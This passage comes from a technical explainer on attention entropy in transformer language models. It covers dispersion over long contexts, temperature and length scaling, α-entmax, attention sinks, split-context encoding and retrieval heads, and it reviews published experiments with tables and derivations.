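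Another experiment by Gao and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They shortened texts from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either hard distractors or random Wikipedia passages, and accuracy improved about equally. Removing only random passages left the roughly 26,000 tokens of hard distractors in place. If random passages compete as weakly as filler, removing them should barely have changed the answer's share of attention. Long texts probably reduce accuracy in some other way too.

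### Lowering the temperature

The simplest way to counter dispersion is to lower θ. This never changes how a head ranks the tokens, so if the head ranks the wrong token first, that token's share of the attention will approach 100% as θ falls.

Before that happens, the right token can still gain attention weight. For example, in a context of 1,000 tokens, the right token might have a logit of 5, a rival 5.5 and all the others 0.

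| θ | Needle | Rival | All other tokens | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 18% | 72% | 5.74 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.37 |

Halving the temperature more than doubles the needle's share of attention, because it takes attention away from the 998 weak competitors. Halving it again reverses most of that gain, and the lost attention goes to the rival. Entropy falls both times, so a drop in entropy doesn't show whether sharpening helped.

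Lowering the softmax temperature helps when attention already ranks items correctly. Mohsenvand trained attention layers on the card game SET, in which they had to judge whether any two cards on a table complete a set with a card in hand. These layers score pairs of cards instead of single tokens, but they use the same softmax. After training on tables of 8 cards, they averaged 72.0% accuracy on tables of 364. Multiplying the trained layers' scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and at zero temperature, where only the top-scoring pairs count, it reached 99.8%. The layers had learned to rank the pairs correctly, but dispersion had lowered their accuracy.

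Veličković and colleagues designed their remedy, adaptive temperature, for heads that may rank the wrong item first. They collected cases from the maximum-finding task in which the right item did not have the highest logit, and found the temperature that maximized that item's weight in each case. They then fitted a curve that predicts this temperature from the entropy of the attention. At test time, the head computes its attention weights, uses their entropy to find a temperature on the curve, and recomputes the weights at that temperature. The method only lowers the temperature and does not change the learned parameters.

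| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains are statistically significant but small next to the losses, partly because the curve doesn't work for very diffuse attention. With the published coefficients, it gives a temperature of 0.79 at an entropy of 1 nat and 0.44 at 3 nats. At 7 nats, which corresponds to equal attention over about 1,100 tokens, it gives an unusable negative temperature. The wrong rankings that Mohsenvand describes would also limit what any temperature could achieve. Veličković and colleagues call their method ad hoc.

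They also tried adaptive temperature on Gemma 2B with CLRS-Text, a set of thirty textbook algorithms written out as text. Adding it only at test time did not work well. They suggest this is because a number often spans several tokens, so a head shouldn't focus on just one. When they also used it during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all thirty algorithms than one fine-tuned with ordinary softmax.

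Gao and colleagues found a similar problem at test time. Lowering the attention temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1 to 0.9 reduced its accuracy at every proportion of hard distractors, although the answer passage had the higher average logit in the retrieval heads. They attribute the loss to the model having learned all its other weights at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature in every head may also have damaged heads that need diffuse attention. Chen and colleagues found that disabling the high-entropy heads did the most harm in Qwen3-0.6B.

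Changing a trained model's attention temperature can sometimes help. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that choosing the temperature to suit the task improved results on regression problems and, for Llama2-7B, on science questions. But these tasks require learning from examples in the prompt rather than finding one distant fact.

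Training at a lower temperature from the start gives better results than lowering it afterwards. *Learning to Focus* (2025) compared language models with 2.7 billion parameters trained at temperatures of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with one trained at 1. All four had higher average scores on standard benchmarks, and the model trained at 0.4 had the highest. A head at temperature 1 could produce exactly the same attention as one at 0.4 if its query weights were 2.5 times as large, so the advantage must come from how training proceeds.

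### Scaling the logits with length

A constant temperature suits one length at best. Scalable-Softmax, which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies the logits by c·ln n, where c is a learned number. If the needle leads its rivals by Δ before scaling, its weight becomes approximately

a = 1 / (1 + n^(1−cΔ))

The needle's share of attention grows with context length if cΔ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At cΔ = 1.1, the share rises from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 80% at a million. At 0.9, it falls from 28% to 20% over the same range. Scaling therefore prevents dispersion only when a token already has a large enough lead, whether or not that token is relevant.

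Theorists have derived very different rules for how fast the logits should grow with context length n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, compare rules that range from √(ln n) to (ln n)², and trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how many other tokens have logits close to the highest. Too little scaling leaves the head unable to separate the top few tokens, while too much makes its entropy collapse. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a factor of n^(2/(d−1)) for a model in which token vectors have d dimensions.

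These rules would give very different results. When a text grows from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, the logits increase by 30% under √(ln n), 70% under ln n and 190% under (ln n)². Under the remaining rule, which depends on d, they increase by only 8% if d is 128. One formula is unlikely to suit every head, since the number of close rivals can differ between heads. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for setting the scale separately for each head. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) let each head of a 120-million-parameter language model learn its own scaling, and found that the resulting curves differed widely.

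Needle tests support scaling attention logits with length. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compares three versions of a model called HypeNet. The version without scaling performed poorly on texts longer than those in its training. Multiplying all logits by 1.5 helped, and multiplying them by a factor that rises with the logarithm of a token's position helped most.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on texts of up to about a million tokens. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to read a collection of documents and output the four-digit code of the one that answers a query. They used 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000 in testing. The table gives the percentage of web-search queries for which the model's first choice was correct.

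| Documents | Ordinary softmax | Constant added to the denominator | Logits scaled by c·ln n | Shortlist of 256 documents | Separate search model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 18.8 | 20.2 |

The search model in the last column represents each document as a single vector and compares it with the query. It also gets worse as the collection grows, so the difficulty of the task, rather than attention, causes much of the decline.

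Gollapudi and colleagues traced the additional decline to layer 19, where the model selects the first digit of the code. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the right document's contribution to the layer's attention output fell from 0.91 of the output's size to 0.01, while the whole output shrank by only 36%. The layer still added a large vector to the residual stream, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents.

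The constant in the denominator lets a head attend to nothing, but it can't raise the right document's weight relative to the others, and it hardly helped. With 10,000 documents, scaling the logits raised the right document's share of layer 19's attention about tenfold, but only from 0.0018 to 0.019. The shortlist keeps the 256 documents with the highest attention scores at layer 16 and hides the rest from later layers. The highest-scoring wrong documents presumably survive this cut, so its success suggests that much of the harm came from the many low-scoring ones, as the dispersion account predicts.

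Ranking had also deteriorated. With 500 documents, for 98% of queries, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first. With 10,000, the figure fell to 8%, and to 14% in the best layer. (A row in Gollapudi and colleagues' main table gives figures close to 100% at every size, which contradicts their text and abstract.) Sharpening can't correct a wrong ranking within a head. But they trained the scaled model with the scaling in place, so it may also have learned to rank documents better.

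They saw a similar decline in Gemini 3 Flash, a proprietary Google model that newer versions have since replaced. It fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. Outsiders can't inspect its attention, so they can't tell from this result whether dispersion caused the decline.

### Exact zeros with α-entmax

The dispersion lemma relies on softmax giving every token a positive weight. The function α-entmax removes that condition by cutting off all tokens below a threshold:

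a_j = [(α−1)s_j − τ]₊^(1/(α−1))

Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax. Larger values of α produce more zeros.

At α = 1.5, the value Vasylenko and colleagues use in their synthetic tasks, a token's weight is the square of s_j/2 − τ. A token that scores at least 2 higher than every other token gets all the attention, and one with a smaller lead Δ gets at least (Δ/2)² of it, so a lead of 1 guarantees at least a quarter. These results hold at any context length, whereas softmax requires a lead of 14.0 to give a token 90% of the attention among 128,000 tokens.

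But α-entmax doesn't change the ranking either, and its errors can be more severe. A needle below the threshold gets exactly zero weight, so the head passes on nothing from it. Small changes to the needle's logit then have no effect on the output, so the logit gets no gradient to raise it during training.

Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combine α-entmax with scaling. Their method, ASEntmax, multiplies the logits by 1 + β(ln n)^γ, where each head calculates β and γ from the current token. A negative γ makes the factor shrink as the text grows. This can help because the logits tend to span a wider range in longer texts, which may cause α-entmax to give zero weight to too many tokens.

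One study trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested them on longer texts with a simple needle-in-a-haystack task from RULER.

| Attention function | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 99.8% | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

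Exact zeros alone made almost no difference at 16,000 tokens, while scaling alone raised accuracy from 0.8% to 75.2%. Combining the two did best, but none of the four models pairs softmax with ASEntmax's more flexible scaling, so the rest of the gain may come from that scaling rather than from the zeros. On a harder needle test at 8,000 tokens, softmax scored 0.0%, α-entmax 7.2%, Scalable-Softmax 14.8% and ASEntmax 25.4%. All four had scored above 99% at the training length.

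Attention weights of exactly zero can also do harm. In a copying task, models trained on sequences of 64 tokens were tested on sequences 32 times as long. Softmax copied 96.1% of these correctly, while α-entmax copied none. ASEntmax copied 96.3%, so its scaling seems to have prevented the harm.

*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives existing language models attention weights of exactly zero through continual pretraining, which is further training of a finished base model. The method uses α-entmax to choose blocks of text and softmax to weight the tokens inside them. Huang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to full softmax attention while skipping 75% of the text. Most of the attention that softmax spreads over a long text therefore seems dispensable, but removing it made the model faster without improving its accuracy.

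## What do special tokens do to attention entropy?

Many trained heads put most of their attention on an attention sink, usually the first token, instead of spreading it over a long text. This lowers their entropy whether or not they have found anything relevant.

### How attention sinks were found

Researchers discovered attention sinks while trying to save memory. As a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. An obvious way to limit this growth is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better.

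| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Line breaks did nearly as well as the original words despite having almost no content, so the position of these tokens matters far more than their meaning. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. Deleting a token with 0.9 of the attention weight makes every remaining weight ten times as large, so a head that was adding little to the residual stream then adds a lot.

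Models differed in how much they depended on these tokens. Without them, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B. Xiao and colleagues ran models on streams of 4 million tokens by keeping the first tokens, but they stress that the method doesn't extend the usable context. The model still can't use text it has discarded.

### How common sinks are and when they appear

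Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the observation into a number. For each head, they average the attention weight that the first token receives from all T queries in a text:

α = (1/T) Σ_i a_i1

Here a_i1 is the weight that query i gives to token 1. A head counts as having a sink if α is above 0.3, and the sink metric is the percentage of the model's heads that have one. The test texts are 64 tokens long, and at that length a head with uniform attention would have an α of about 0.07. The metric tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons need texts of the same length.

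By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink, as do 77% in the older GPT2-XL. Sinks also appear in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. They persist when the input is random tokens, where there is nothing to retrieve. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions hardly changes them.

To see when sinks form, Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and grew to 18% of heads by the end. When they trained for the same number of steps on much less data, the sink disappeared.

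Training context length also affects how many attention sinks form. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained models of about 120 million parameters at several context lengths, each on the same total number of tokens. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts had many more. All the models reached similar losses.

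They also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, using a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share of heads with a sink was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. (Their introduction says almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to the first token, but the table counts heads.) These figures aren't comparable with the 99% for Llama-3-8B, which was measured with a different threshold.

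### Fixing, moving and removing the first token

Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text, and this token often becomes the sink, but other tokens can too. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink stayed on the first token and grew slightly stronger. When they randomised the first two tokens, it moved mostly to the second. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every text, it moved to that token.

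Barbero and colleagues varied the beginning token more systematically. Training texts usually join several documents, and in some runs the researchers blocked attention between documents.

| Training | First token in the test | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beginning token | Ordinary | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Beginning token always first | Beginning token | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Beginning token always first | Ordinary | 0.05% | 7.56 |
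| Documents separated, no beginning token | Ordinary | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Documents separated, beginning token before each | Beginning token | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Documents separated, beginning token before each | Ordinary | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Documents separated, beginning token always first | Beginning token | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Documents separated, beginning token always first | Ordinary | 0.00% | 7.78 |

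A model trained with the beginning token always in first position fails badly without it. Its loss is then 7.56, a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 when the token is present. But leaving the token out of training altogether does no harm, because an ordinary first token becomes the attention sink instead.

Across the six working combinations, the share of heads with a sink ranges from 28% to 91%, while the loss stays between 2.67 and 2.70. A model can apparently predict text about equally well with very different numbers of sinks, though loss averaged over ordinary text may miss effects on retrieval.

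### Three explanations

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, whose weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls this explanation widely discussed.

It also has good experimental support. Gu and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with different attention functions, some of which don't force the weights to sum to 1.

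| Attention function | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights not rescaled | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |

In a comparison of two models with 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with unscaled sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to a fixed total brought the sinks back, which suggests that the fixed total causes them.

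In the last row, the extra key became the sink in 73% of heads. Attending to it adds nothing to the residual stream, because its value is zero. When Gu and colleagues gave it a large fixed value instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. Heads therefore seem to use a sink to produce as little output as possible. An ordinary first token also works, since its value vector in Llama-3-8B is much shorter than average. Its key is also short, but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gives it a high logit.

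Giving a head somewhere to put surplus attention weight doesn't by itself help it locate tokens. Gollapudi and colleagues added a constant to the softmax denominator, which works like an extra key with a zero value vector, and it hardly helped.

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks protect the model from over-mixing, which ends in rank collapse. They bound how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers. Up to a constant, the bound is a sum over all paths from i to j through the layers, with each path weighted by the product of the attention weights along it and an extra term for the residual connection. If a sink takes 0.9 of the weight everywhere, the weights between ordinary tokens shrink about tenfold, and a path that crosses between tokens three times counts about a thousandth as much. The bound leaves out the effect of the change on the attention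 weights.

This account predicts more attention sinks in deeper models and longer contexts, which is what they found. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt from "greatest" to "best" altered the other tokens' vectors more when the beginning token was missing. But if Gemma depends on that token as much as the models in the table did, removing it may disrupt much else besides the mixing between tokens.

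Low entropy alone does not prevent over-mixing. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes results showing that sharper attention delays over-mixing in graph neural networks but does not prevent it. These networks pass information between connected points much as attention does between tokens. In a transformer, if every token put 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a long value vector, all of them would receive nearly the same large addition and become more alike. The sink's effect stays small because its value vector is short.

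The surplus-weight and over-mixing accounts complement each other. Because a head's attention weights have a fixed total, the head needs a sink in order to do little, and limiting over-mixing is one reason doing little could be useful. Barbero and colleagues show a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning token. For tasks like this, where the model must respond only to a trigger, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax attention cannot do without a sink.

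Sinks may also be partly a by-product of optimisation. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, lower learning rates produced fewer sinks, even with longer training to compensate. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, produced more sinks up to a point. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%, but the loss worsened from 3.72 to 3.80, which would be odd if sinks formed only because they helped the model. Varre and colleagues make the by-product explanation more plausible by proving that softmax attention can concentrate even when it doesn't need to, but their proof uses a simplified head and doesn't explain why the sink is the first token in nearly every text.

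One candidate for the by-product mechanism is massive activations, a few extremely large entries in the sink token's residual stream. They often occur with sinks. But *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* notes in its review of other work that changes to a model's normalisation layers can suppress these entries without removing the sinks.

### Separating the sink from the rest

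Whatever causes sinks, their effect on entropy follows from the formula. Let s be the sink's attention weight. Divide every other token's weight by 1 − s, so that the results b_j = a_j/(1−s) sum to 1. Substituting a_j = (1−s)b_j into the definition of entropy gives

H = −s ln s − Σ_j (1−s)b_j [ln(1−s) + ln b_j]

Since the b_j sum to 1, this simplifies to

H = h(s) + (1−s)H_rest, with h(s) = −s ln s − (1−s) ln(1−s)

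The first term, h(s), is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. H_rest, the entropy of the remaining attention, is multiplied by the weight outside the sink.

The head in the earlier example puts 0.9 of its weight on an irrelevant first token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others. Its total entropy is 0.33 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 1.02 nats. H_rest is 6.91 nats, its maximum, so the weights don't favor any of the 999 tokens that could contain the answer. The table compares this head with three others in a text of 1,000 tokens.

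| Weight on the sink | Weight on the needle | All other tokens, evenly | H | H_rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 1.02 | 6.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.8991 | 6.54 | 6.91 |

The first head has lower total entropy than the third, although the third gives the needle nearly half its attention and the first gives it no more than any other non-sink token. With the sink removed, the two heads that found the needle have the same low entropy, and the other two have maximum entropy.

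A growing sink can therefore look like sharpening. With H_rest held fixed, the slope of total entropy is

dH/ds = ln((1−s)/s) − H_rest

Entropy falls as the sink's weight s grows, provided s is above 1/(1 + e^(H_rest)). If the remaining attention is spread evenly over 999 tokens, that threshold is only 0.001. If training then raises s from 0.5 to 0.9, total entropy drops from 4.15 to 1.02 nats, even though the other tokens' relative weights stay the same. Studies that report a fall in entropy should therefore also report s and H_rest.

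The weight outside the sink can affect the head's output more than its size suggests. In the second row of the table, the needle has a tenth of the sink's weight. If the sink's value vector is a twentieth as long as the needle's, the needle still contributes twice as much to the output as the sink. But when s is very close to 1 and the other values are of ordinary length, H_rest describes attention that hardly affects the output.

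Removing only the first token may not be enough. Llama-2-7B needed four initial tokens before its perplexity fully recovered, and Gu and colleagues cite work that found sinks on full stops and line breaks. If s is the total weight on several sinks and H_sink the entropy of attention among them, the formula becomes

H = h(s) + sH_sink + (1−s)H_rest

### Learned tokens

Some researchers add special tokens to improve attention, and two groups have measured the effect on entropy. *Hymba* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a family of small language models that combine attention heads with state space heads, which compress earlier text into a running summary. The models put 128 learned "meta tokens" before every text. In a 300-million-parameter version, adding these tokens raised average accuracy on two recall tasks from 48.0% to 51.8%, and the entropy of the attention heads fell overall.

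Dong and colleagues take lower entropy as a sign of stronger retrieval, but a few meta tokens that act as sinks would lower total entropy even if attention to the text stayed as diffuse as before. Only H_rest from the decomposition could show which happened. Recall did improve, and the attention heads seem to be responsible, since the same tokens raised recall by only 0.1 points in a model with state space heads alone. The tokens may have sharpened attention to the text, or they may have given the heads a harmless place to put surplus weight.

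In *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) scattered meta-tokens through the training text of a 152-million-parameter model and added an attention layer in which these tokens attend only to one another. They then compared each meta-token with a version whose embedding (its input vector) was set to zero. The learned embedding gave the token higher logits and lowered attention entropy.

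Recall also depended on the embedding. In one test of recalling an item from a list, zeroing the embedding reduced accuracy from 100% to 17%. But this task has a meta-token near the answer, so a head that attends to the meta-token can locate the answer. An ordinary document has no such marker near the relevant clause.

Shah and colleagues also offer a theorem that raising the logit of one token always lowers entropy. This is true only under a condition that their proof assumes, namely that the token already has the largest weight. If we raise token j's logit s_j and leave the others alone, the slope is

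dH/ds_j = −a_j(ln a_j + H)

Raising a token's logit therefore lowers entropy only if its weight a_j is greater than e^(−H), or one divided by the effective number of attended tokens. Below that threshold, entropy rises. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the second token's logit until the weights are equal increases entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Likewise, when a head begins to attend to a needle that had very little weight, its attention can become less sharp at first.

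### Reading a context in separate pieces

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about special tokens, entropy and retrieval in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*. They split a context into pieces and had the model encode each piece separately, with position numbers starting from zero. Only the query at the end, such as a question, could attend to all the pieces. With P equal pieces, encoding the context takes about 1/P as many query-key comparisons, which makes the method attractive for collections of independent documents.

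The tests used Llama-3.1-8B without further training, so the model had never seen input in this form. They covered four kinds of task: predicting the last 1,000 tokens of a long text, classifying a sentence from examples in the prompt, answering questions from retrieved documents, and synthetic recall, which combines three needle tests from RULER with looking up entries in a structured list. These results are for contexts of 4,000 tokens.

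| Pieces | Text prediction (perplexity) | Learning from examples | Questions on documents | Synthetic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary attention) | 5.54 | 55.20% | 61.25% | 99.88% |
| 2 | 5.83 | 50.80% | 61.50% | 93.81% |
| 4 | 6.29 | 36.40% | 59.25% | 79.19% |
| 8 | 6.91 | 29.20% | 53.50% | 25.94% |
| 16 | 7.69 | 21.00% | 49.00% | 3.38% |
| 64 | 9.35 | 5.00% | 45.00% | 0.00% |

Synthetic recall fell most, even though a needle lies within a single piece and can usually be understood without the others. Performance on document questions fell less, perhaps because the model can answer some of them from memory. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B followed the same pattern, with synthetic recall falling to 1.31% and 0.31% at 16 pieces.

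The entropy of the query's attention, averaged over all layers and heads, rose with the number of pieces. Its correlation with perplexity in text prediction was about 0.95, and the other tasks showed similar patterns. But splitting the context into more pieces also harmed performance, so any other internal quantity that changed steadily with the number of pieces would also correlate strongly with performance.

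Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to the keys. Key vectors normally get longer further into a text, but in separately encoded pieces they stay shorter, especially at the first token of each piece. The attention logits were also smaller in average absolute value, which usually means flatter attention. This average is an imperfect measure of flatness because adding the same constant to every logit changes it without changing any attention weight.

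Entropy also rises for a simpler reason: each piece has its own first token, so the query has many sinks to attend to. Suppose a single sink holds 80% of the weight and H_rest is 5 nats, for a total entropy of 1.50 nats. With 16 sinks at that same logit, the sinks together take 98.5% of the weight, and total entropy rises to 2.89 nats. The text's share falls from 20% to 1.5%, while H_rest doesn't change. In this example, entropy rises because there are more sinks, and the model may fail because less attention reaches the text. Gu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they gave Llama-3-8B a text of one token repeated 64 times. Every copy behaved like a first token, and the sink metric fell to zero because the copies shared the attention.

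### Two ways to lower the entropy

Zhang and colleagues recognised that the correlation didn't establish a cause, so they lowered entropy in two ways and checked whether performance recovered.

The first method puts the same short prefix before every piece. The prefix is usually an instruction to answer the question from the following contexts, but a few line breaks also worked. It serves as a common sink, so the pieces no longer have one each. The second method, selective attention, scores each piece by the sum of its five largest attention weights. It then lets the query attend only to the highest-scoring pieces, two by default, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

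| | Shared prefix | Selective attention |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Lower than without it, but still above ordinary attention | Lower, sometimes below ordinary attention |
| Text prediction | Improved | Improved |
| Learning from examples | Improved, and the better of the two | Improved |
| Questions on documents | Improved | Improved, and the better of the two |
| Synthetic recall | Improved | Improved, and the better of the two |

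The gains were clearest with many pieces, and combining the two methods gave the best balance across tasks. Results probably differed between tasks because a needle or an answer usually lies in one or two pieces, while learning to classify from examples may require more pieces than selective attention keeps.

In Qwen2-7B, the prefix reduced entropy less and improved performance less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model depends less on sinks. The result is consistent with entropy driving performance, but also with sinks affecting both entropy and performance.

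### Did lower entropy cause the improvement?

We can't tell from the shared prefix whether lower entropy improved the answers, because the prefix changes much more than entropy. It makes the keys at the start of each piece less abnormal, raises the logits and gives the query one familiar sink instead of many. The tokens in each piece also attend to the prefix as the model encodes them, which changes their residual streams and therefore their values. Any of these changes could have improved the answers, with lower entropy as a side effect.

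Selective attention is a cleaner test because, within a layer, it changes only the attention weights, not the keys or values. But it also limits which text the query can use, so an improvement could come from removing irrelevant pieces rather than from sharper attention. Varying the number of pieces kept helps separate these two explanations. These results are for 8,000 tokens split into 64 pieces.

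| Pieces kept | Learning from examples | Questions on documents | Synthetic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 10.80% | 33.00% | 0.00% |
| 10 | 28.60% | 44.50% | 5.25% |
| 5 | 36.00% | 48.75% | 14.69% |
| 2 | 33.00% | 48.50% | 24.88% |
| 1 | 26.00% | 45.75% | 21.56% |
| Ordinary attention, no splitting | 66.00% | 60.25% | 99.50% |

Keeping only one piece of text should give the lowest attention entropy, because it leaves the least text to spread attention over, but it wasn't the best choice for any of the three tasks. This suggests that accuracy depends on more than how sharp attention is.

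The method of choosing pieces also affected recall. Synthetic recall was 17.62% when each head chose its own two pieces for every query token, and 24.88% when the heads in a layer pooled their strongest weights to make one choice for the whole query. Both methods used the same number of pieces, so the gain probably came from choosing the right ones more often. Pooling lets a few heads that have located the needle determine which pieces all the heads in the layer use.

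Even the best setting recovered only a quarter of the synthetic recall that ordinary attention achieves. The remaining loss must come from either the attention within the selected pieces or the values the heads read there. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the separately encoded pieces' keys with keys from an ordinary run and keeping their values. This should bring the attention weights close to normal, although the queries can still differ in later layers.

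In text prediction, the replaced keys did better than the prefix and selective attention. In the other three tasks they didn't always do so, which means nearly normal attention weights weren't enough and separate encoding had damaged the values too. The reverse swap, with values from the ordinary run and keys from the separate one, gave much worse results, which Zhang and colleagues call meaningless. Where the heads attend clearly matters in this setting, but the title's claim that entropy is "a key factor" goes further than the evidence. None of the experiments lowered entropy while keeping both the values and the share of attention on the relevant piece constant.

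## Does sharp attention land on the relevant token?

### Distance, concentration and relevance

A head's attention can be distant, concentrated or relevant without being the other two. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured distance and concentration for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 10,000 sentences from a Wikipedia collection that averages about 28 tokens per sentence. For each head, they calculated the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention, and used average entropy to measure concentration. They excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of the total, and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, so their entropy corresponds to H_rest.

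Across heads, distance and entropy had a correlation of 0.61, so heads that attended further back also tended to be more diffuse. This is partly because a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens necessarily attends to distant ones. In a 28-token sentence, such a head would have an average distance of about 7. Many heads in the first two layers had high entropy of this kind.

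One head in layer 5 (counting from 0) was an exception to this pattern. It had the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, 0.41, less than if it had split its attention equally between two tokens. It attended to words in repeated phrases, much as an induction head does. Attention in GPT-2 could therefore be both distant and sharp, but for most heads it was one or the other. The sentences contained no question, so Vig and Belinkov had no relevant token to compare the attention with.

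### The retrieval score

Needle tests provide the relevant tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used them to find heads that copy the answer out of the text, which they named retrieval heads. Each time the model writes a token of the answer, they check which earlier token has the head's largest attention weight. The head has copied a token if that earlier token lies inside the needle and is the same as the one the model writes. Then

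retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens

Suppose the needle is "a sandwich in Dolores Park" and each word is one token. A head might behave like this:

| Token the model writes | Token with the head's largest weight | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| a | "a" in the needle | Yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
| in | The first token of the text | No |
| Dolores | "Park" in the needle | No, a different token |
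| Park | "Park" in an unrelated essay | No, outside the needle |

This head copied two tokens out of five, so its retrieval score is 0.4.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, covering three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3 to 6% of heads qualified, while 45 to 73% scored zero. The pattern held in four model families. The strongest heads copied at least one token in every test, and weaker ones responded only to certain words.

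Continual pretraining on long texts hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads. The heads' scores in a base model and its long-context version had a correlation above 0.8. Llama-2-7B already had its retrieval heads when it could read only 4,000 tokens, so the extra training seems to have extended the range of existing heads instead of creating new ones.

The retrieval score indicates very little about sharpness, because it depends only on which token gets the most weight. In a text of 50,000 tokens, a head that gives the right token 2% of its weight and spreads the rest evenly gets full credit, although its entropy is 10.70 nats out of a possible 10.82. A head that gives 60% to an attention sink and 40% to the right token gets no credit, although its entropy is only 0.67 nats.

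### What masking the heads did

Wu and colleagues tested whether retrieval heads matter by masking them, which removes their contribution to the model. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads did much less harm.

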